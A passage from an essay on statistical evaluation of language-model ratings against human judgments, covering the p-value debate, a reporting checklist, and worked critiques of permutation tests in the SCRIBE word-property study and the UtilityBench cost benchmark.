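The lowest score, about 41%, is compatible with random guessing on 92 pairs, even before allowing for the overlap. Baig and colleagues found every model except Fable 5 within two standard deviations of chance. A model reliably below 50% would be interesting, because reversing its choices would predict the researchers' preferences better than chance.

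Models that score near chance may still have some research judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a related ability by results instead of opinions. Models planned experiments on eight research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Planning experiments on a given problem is a different task from choosing a problem. Even so, a model can disagree with the researchers in *TASTE* because it judges badly or because the labels are partly a matter of taste, and a correlation with the labels can't show which is the cause.

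### The debate over statistical significance

The principles in the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) cover several of the problems above. A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result, and scientific or business decisions shouldn't depend only on whether it passes a threshold. Another principle is full reporting, because a p-value is hard to interpret if readers don't know how many analyses the researchers ran.

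Statisticians then disagreed about what to do with the threshold. In 2018, 72 researchers proposed lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. In 2019, an editorial by Wasserstein, Allen Schirm and Lazar advised researchers to stop using the phrase "statistically significant". The same month, Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane made a similar case in *Nature*, with more than 800 signatories. They objected mainly to treating a nonsignificant result as proof of no effect. John Ioannidis replied that without a threshold, researchers would find it easier to present any result as a success. In 2021, a task force of the American Statistical Association took a middle position, concluding that p-values and significance tests make research more rigorous when people apply and interpret them properly.

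For annotation studies, a stricter threshold would solve little. The p-value of 0.0002 in *T1-Bench* is far below 0.005, but that doesn't make the judge more useful. Ioannidis has a point, however, because someone usually has to make a yes-or-no decision about a grader, and a standard fixed in advance is harder to bend. That standard should be a useful correlation, not just a nonzero one. For a benchmark such as *TASTE*, where guessing is a real possibility, the ordinary test against chance is still worth running first.

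### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a correlation between model scores and human labels:

- **The purpose.** State what the grader is for and the smallest correlation that would be good enough, both fixed before the test.
- **The items.** Give their number, where they came from, how many separate sources they have and how the sample was chosen.
- **The people.** Say how many there were, what they knew, how many rated each item and how the study combined their ratings.
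- **The correlation.** Name the coefficient and give a 95% interval, with a scatter plot and the average score in each column.
- **Human agreement.** Compare the model with one person against the same panel, and show the results separately for items on which people agreed and disagreed.
- **The test.** Give the direction, which labels the shuffle could swap, the number of shuffles, the seed and the exact p-value.
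- **Everything tried.** List every model, prompt and setting with its result, including the failures, and say how the analysis corrected for the choice among them.
- **The model.** Give the exact version, the full prompt, the settings and the date, so that others can repeat the scoring.

In *T1-Bench*, the judge's coherence scores on 60 conversations from 12 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with the average grade of six people (95% interval 0.23 to 0.64, p = 0.0002 by the textbook formula). Another person's grades would be expected to reach a correlation of about 0.79.

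## Two published tests checked step by step

Two papers from October 2026 compare models' ratings with people's and use a permutation test to check the correlation. In both, no shuffle produced a correlation as high as the real one, so the p-values are as small as the number of shuffles allows. But the two tests keep different things fixed when they shuffle, so their results support different conclusions.

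### 535 words and 65 properties

In 2016 the neurologist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues published ratings of 535 English words on 65 properties, such as whether a word is associated with something loud, something large or something that makes people happy. Each published rating is the average of people's scores from 0 to 6. Psychologists call such a collection *norms*. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had four open language models rate the same words on the same properties, one word and one property at a time, and averaged the four answers into an ensemble. They built this system, also called SCRIBE, to describe the meanings of words in long stories and use them to predict the brain activity of people listening.

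The ratings form a table of 535 × 65 = 34,775 scores. The researchers calculated Pearson's $r$ separately for each word, across its 65 properties, and averaged the 535 correlations. The average was 0.77 for the ensemble and 0.74 for the best single model.

The paper's permutation test shuffled the "concept-property assignments" 1,000 times. The most natural reading is that any of the 34,775 scores could land anywhere in the table. The null hypothesis is then that a score is unrelated to both the word and the property. No shuffle reached the real value, and the paper reports p < 0.001. It gives no formula for the p-value, but adding one to both the number of shuffles that reached the real value (0) and the total number of shuffles (1,000) gives 1/1,001 ≈ 0.000999, so the claim just holds. If one shuffle had reached the real value, the p-value would have been about 0.002.

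The paper reports ten such tests, one on the correlation and one on the squared error for each of the four models and the ensemble. It mentions no correction for multiple tests, but all ten results pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005. Choosing among prompts wouldn't explain the result either. The researchers used the prompt with the highest ensemble correlation of the nine they tried, but rewording it or changing the scale lowered the correlation by at most 0.015.

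The ten p-values are identical, although the models differ a lot. Mistral 7B's average correlation was only 0.61. Llama 3.1 70B had a higher correlation than Qwen 2.5 7B (0.74 against 0.69) but also a larger squared error (1.53 against 1.32), probably because Qwen's ratings were closer in overall level to the human ratings.

### A model that knows only the averages

Some properties get higher ratings than others. For example, many more words name things people can see than things they can taste. A model that ignored the word and always gave each property's average rating would rate "thunder" and "apricot" identically on all 65 properties. Its scores would still correlate with the human ratings of most words, because each word's ratings tend to be higher on properties with higher averages.

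To see how easily this model would pass the test, start with the width of the null distribution. After a shuffle, one word's correlation across 65 properties has a variance of 1/64. The average over 535 words therefore has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{64 \times 535}} = 0.0054.$$

An average correlation of 0.02 would be enough for p < 0.001. Let $v$ be the share of the variation among a word's 65 ratings that comes from the property averages. If the rest of the variation is unrelated to the averages, the model's correlation with that word's ratings is $\sqrt{v}$.

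| Share of a word's variation due to property averages | Correlation of the averages-only model | Distance from zero in shuffled standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 19 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 59 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 93 |

The averages-only model would get the same p-value as SCRIBE in every row. Their p-values would still match if the researchers had shuffled the 65 scores within each word, because that also separates scores from their properties.

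Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with the same norms. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, they trained a regression to predict 62 of the properties from word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. The correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.01 when they filled the norms with random numbers. They warn that these norms can give unexpectedly good results even for nonsensical feature values, so beating random numbers proves little.

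Personality psychologists have a similar problem when they compare a person's own ratings with a friend's across many traits. Most people resemble the average person, so a friend who simply describes the average person will seem to know the person being rated. In *The impostor phenomenon in the eye of knowledgeable others*, people's ratings of themselves had an average correlation of 0.47 with their mothers' ratings of them. This fell to 0.29 after the researchers removed what is typical of people in general.

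### Moving whole words

The averages-only model fails if the shuffle keeps every score with its property:

1. Leave the human ratings where they are.
2. Draw one random order of the 535 words, and give each word the complete row of 65 model scores that belongs to another word (or, occasionally, its own).
3. Calculate the 535 correlations again and average them.
4. Repeat, and find the share of arrangements with an average at least as high as the real one.

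The null hypothesis is now that the model's ratings don't depend on which word is being rated. The averages-only model gives every word the same row, so each shuffle reproduces its observed correlation exactly, and its p-value is 1.

An analyst could instead shuffle each property's 535 scores separately. This also excludes the averages-only model, but it breaks the links between properties. Words that make people happy also tend to be pleasant, in both the human and the model ratings, so a word's 65 properties don't provide 65 independent chances to match. Shuffling them separately makes the null distribution too narrow, as a free shuffle does for texts from the same website, and moving whole rows avoids this by keeping each word's scores together.

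The centre of the whole-word null distribution is the average correlation between the model's ratings of one word and people's ratings of a randomly chosen word. If it were 0.40, for example, more than half of the 0.77 would reflect what words have in common.

Changing the statistic is another option. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (Allik, Borkenau and colleagues, 2015) recommends standardizing each trait before comparing profiles. Here that means giving each property a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the words, separately for people and for the model. Utsumi (2018), in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, analysed the same 535 words and reported both a correlation for each property across the words and a correlation for each word across the properties. The averages-only model can't do well on the per-property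 correlation, because it gives all 535 words the same score on each property. Utsumi's best predictions from word vectors averaged 0.63 on this measure. Kolling and colleagues report only the average per-word correlation, so their figure can't be compared with Utsumi's 0.63.

A model could pass even the whole-word shuffle just by recognizing verbs. The 535 words consist of 434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives, and the verbs score higher on movement. Shuffling rows within word categories, such as animals or emotions, would test whether the model can distinguish one animal from another.

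### Ratings from 921 participants

SCRIBE would almost certainly pass the whole-word test, judging by a second study in the same paper. The researchers chose 54 properties and six words for each. According to the norms, two of the six words had a low rating on the property, two a middling one and two a high one. Every property therefore has about the same average rating over its six words, so knowing that average is little use here. One of the 324 word-property pairs had a faulty sentence, which left 323.

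People rated each pair in three conditions: the word alone, the word in a sentence written to weaken the property, and the word in a sentence written to strengthen it. For "bus" and movement, one sentence had the bus parked at a station and the other had it speeding down a highway. The 921 participants gave about 12 ratings per item. Kolling and colleagues repeatedly drew eight of each item's ratings at random and compared their average with the ensemble's score. They calculated the correlation across all 323 pairs together rather than separately for each word.

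| Condition | Ensemble's r | Noise ceiling | Share of ceiling (95% interval) | One more person's expected r | Squared error | Squared error after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening sentence | 0.69 | 0.86 | 81% (74 to 86) | 0.45 | 2.64 | 5.71 |
| Word alone | 0.73 | 0.92 | 80% (75 to 85) | 0.58 | 2.59 | 6.53 |
| Strengthening sentence | 0.64 | 0.85 | 75% (67 to 82) | 0.42 | 2.31 | 4.80 |

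The column for one more person, which is not in the paper, comes from the noise-ceiling formulas and the reported reliability of a single rating. That reliability was 0.40 for words alone and 0.27 and 0.24 in the two kinds of sentence.

The permutation tests are again significant at p ≤ 0.001 with 1,000 shuffles. The 323 pairs aren't independent, since each property appears in six of them, but even if each property counted as a single item, a correlation of 0.64 on 54 items would still have a p-value below 0.000001.

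The paper equates 100% of the ceiling with human-level agreement, which is too strict, since one person would reach only 63% for words alone and about 50% in sentences. The researchers calculate that the ensemble matches people's average ratings as well as 2.6 to 5.1 people would. However, reaching 80% of the ceiling means that the ensemble's scores account for only about 64% (0.80 squared) of the variation that a perfect model would explain.

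Agreement between two groups of people is a better benchmark. For words alone, the 2016 norms had a correlation of 0.77 with the new participants' ratings, only slightly above the ensemble's 0.73. *How the Brain Dynamically Constructs Sentence-Level Meanings From Word-Level Features* reports about 30 ratings per word for an earlier version of the norms, with 242 words. If both groups judge alike, an average of 30 people should correlate at about 0.89 with an average of eight. The observed correlation is lower, so the two groups evidently differed in more than random noise, and part of the ensemble's distance from the ceiling may also be a difference of the kind found between groups of people.

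Part of the squared error comes from the average level of the scores, which doesn't affect a permutation test of the correlation. The ensemble's scores for words alone were on average 1.04 points lower than people's, which accounts for 1.04² ≈ 1.09 of the squared error of 2.59. Adding about one point to every score would reduce the error to roughly 1.5. A perfect model would still have an error of 0.36 because the average of eight ratings is noisy. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who relies on the absolute scores may have to recalibrate them.

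#### Whether the ensemble follows the context

The correlations within each condition don't establish that the ensemble responds to the sentences as people do, because strong associations stay relatively strong in any sentence. In the strengthening sentences, people's ratings averaged 3.36 for pairs with low ratings in the norms, 4.33 for middling pairs and 4.98 for high ones. Suppose a rater ignored the sentence and gave each pair a 1, 2 or 3 according to its level in the norms. This rater's correlation with people's average ratings can be worked out from the published means and standard deviations:

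| Condition | Rater who ignores the sentence | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening sentence | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Word alone | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Strengthening sentence | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The ensemble has a clear advantage on the weakening sentences and a small one on the strengthening sentences. Its figures are slightly higher than before because they use all the ratings instead of eight per item.

The ensemble's average scores move in the right direction, from 1.58 in the weakening sentences to 2.18 for words alone and 3.54 in the strengthening sentences. People's averages are 2.67, 3.23 and 4.23. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, wrote the sentences, but the order is the same without its ratings. To test whether the ensemble also gets the size of each shift right, an analyst could calculate the change between the two sentences for every pair, correlate people's changes with the ensemble's,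 and shuffle the ensemble's changes across pairs.

### 1,500 questions in 38 groups

*UtilityBench* is a benchmark of 15,000 questions that penalizes a wrong answer more if the mistake would do more harm. To set the penalties, language models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a mistake would have the most and least serious consequences. The researchers then used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each item from many comparisons, to turn these choices into one score per question.

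To check the scores against people's judgments, the researchers drew 1,500 questions after the costs were final. Half were answerable, and half called for a refusal, for example because they lacked necessary information. The researchers arranged the questions in 1,500 sets of four, and three people from a pool of 25 master's and doctoral students judged each set. A question appeared in four sets on average, so its human score rests on about 12 judgments. Over the 1,500 questions, the human and model scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.71.

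People and models probably agree that mistakes on medical exam questions are worse than mistakes on competition mathematics, and this alone could produce a significant result if scores were shuffled across all questions. The researchers therefore divided the questions into 38 groups by source and answerability and shuffled the model scores only within each group. Their null hypothesis is that the model scores are exchangeable within every group.

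The paper doesn't list the sizes of the 38 groups, but the sample followed the proportions of the benchmark, so we can estimate the sizes of the 17 groups of answerable questions, one for each source. The largest has about 135 questions, from a collection called SuperGPQA, and the smallest has about three, from a mathematics tournament. The other 21 groups contain the 750 questions that call for a refusal, an average of about 36 each. Three questions can be ordered in only six ways, so tiny groups add almost nothing to the test, but the large groups provide more than enough arrangements.

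None of the 9,999 shuffles reached a correlation of 0.71. The researchers used the formula that Phipson and Smyth recommend, so the p-value is 1/10,000 = 0.0001. They ran a single one-sided test, so the p-value needs no correction for multiple testing. The result supports their conclusion that the agreement goes beyond broad differences between sources.

### How much agreement lies within the groups

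The p-value doesn't show how strong the agreement within the groups is. The reported 0.71 covers all 1,500 questions, so it includes the differences between groups that the shuffle was meant to set aside. Let $s$ be the share of the variation in ranks that lies between groups, and suppose it is the same for people and models. Then

$$\rho = s\,\rho_B + (1-s)\,\rho_W,$$

where $\rho_B$ is the correlation between the group averages and $\rho_W$ is the correlation within groups. Shuffling within groups makes the second term average zero, so the null distribution is centred at $s\rho_B$. Its standard deviation is about $(1-s)/\sqrt{1500-38}$ if the groups have similar spreads.

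Suppose the group averages agree perfectly, so that $\rho_B = 1$. The same overall correlation of 0.71 could then arise in very different ways:

| Share of variation between groups | Centre of the shuffled correlations | Correlation within groups | Distance of 0.71 from the centre in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.64 | 24 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.52 | 20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 11 |

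All three rows would give p = 0.0001, and a correlation of only about 0.11 within groups would usually be enough to do so. The researchers must have calculated the 9,999 shuffled correlations, and their average would largely settle the matter. Ranking the questions within each group and correlating those ranks would answer it directly.

The groups also don't separate subjects within a source. SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines, so people and models could agree within it because both rate mistakes in medicine as worse than mistakes in history. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since a question's subject is a good clue to the harm a wrong answer can do. But the benchmark assigns a separate cost to each question, and costs that depended mainly on the subject would be much less specific.

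Spearman's correlation also depends only on the order of the costs, while the benchmark uses their size. The costs run from 0.07 to 104.7, so one mistake at the highest cost counts as much as about 1,500 at the lowest. Squaring all the costs would leave the correlation and the p-value unchanged but would greatly change the models' results. Comparing the human and model scores before they are converted to costs, using Pearson's $r$ and a scatter plot, would be a first check on the sizes.

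Finally, the researchers report no human benchmark for the correlation of 0.71. They attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of predicting consequences, which is plausible, but 12 judgments per question also leave noise. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.6, the noise ceiling is 0.77, and the models are close to it. If the reliability is 0.9, the ceiling is 0.95, and they fall well short. The researchers could estimate the reliability from the data they already have by splitting each set's judgments into two halves, fitting a separate scale to each half and correlating the two scales. They found that the correlation rises with more human or model judgments, but averaging away noise has this effect whether the final agreement is good or mediocre.

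### Both papers against the same questions

| Question | Kolling and colleagues, published norms | Kolling and colleagues, 921 participants | *UtilityBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the statistic? | Average of 535 correlations, one per word: 0.77 | Pearson's r over 323 pairs: 0.64 to 0.73 | Spearman's ρ over 1,500 questions: 0.71 |
| What does the shuffle move? | Scores, apparently across the whole table | Scores, across all pairs | Scores, within 38 groups |
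| What is the null hypothesis? | Scores are unrelated to words and properties | Scores are unrelated to the pairs | Scores are unrelated to the questions within a group |
| How many shuffles? | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,999 |
| Which p-value formula? | Not stated; adding one gives 1/1,001 | Not stated; adding one gives 1/1,001 | Adding one: 1/10,000 |
| How many tests? | Ten, no correction reported | Six for the ensemble, no correction reported | One |
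| What standard beyond chance? | None | Noise ceiling and the 2016 norms | None |
| What does the result support? | The ratings beat random scores, as property averages alone would | The ensemble orders the pairs better than one person would, with scores that are too low | Some agreement within sources, of unknown strength |
| Which check is missing? | A shuffle of whole words | A correlation between the changes from one sentence to the other | The correlation within groups and the reliability of the human scores |
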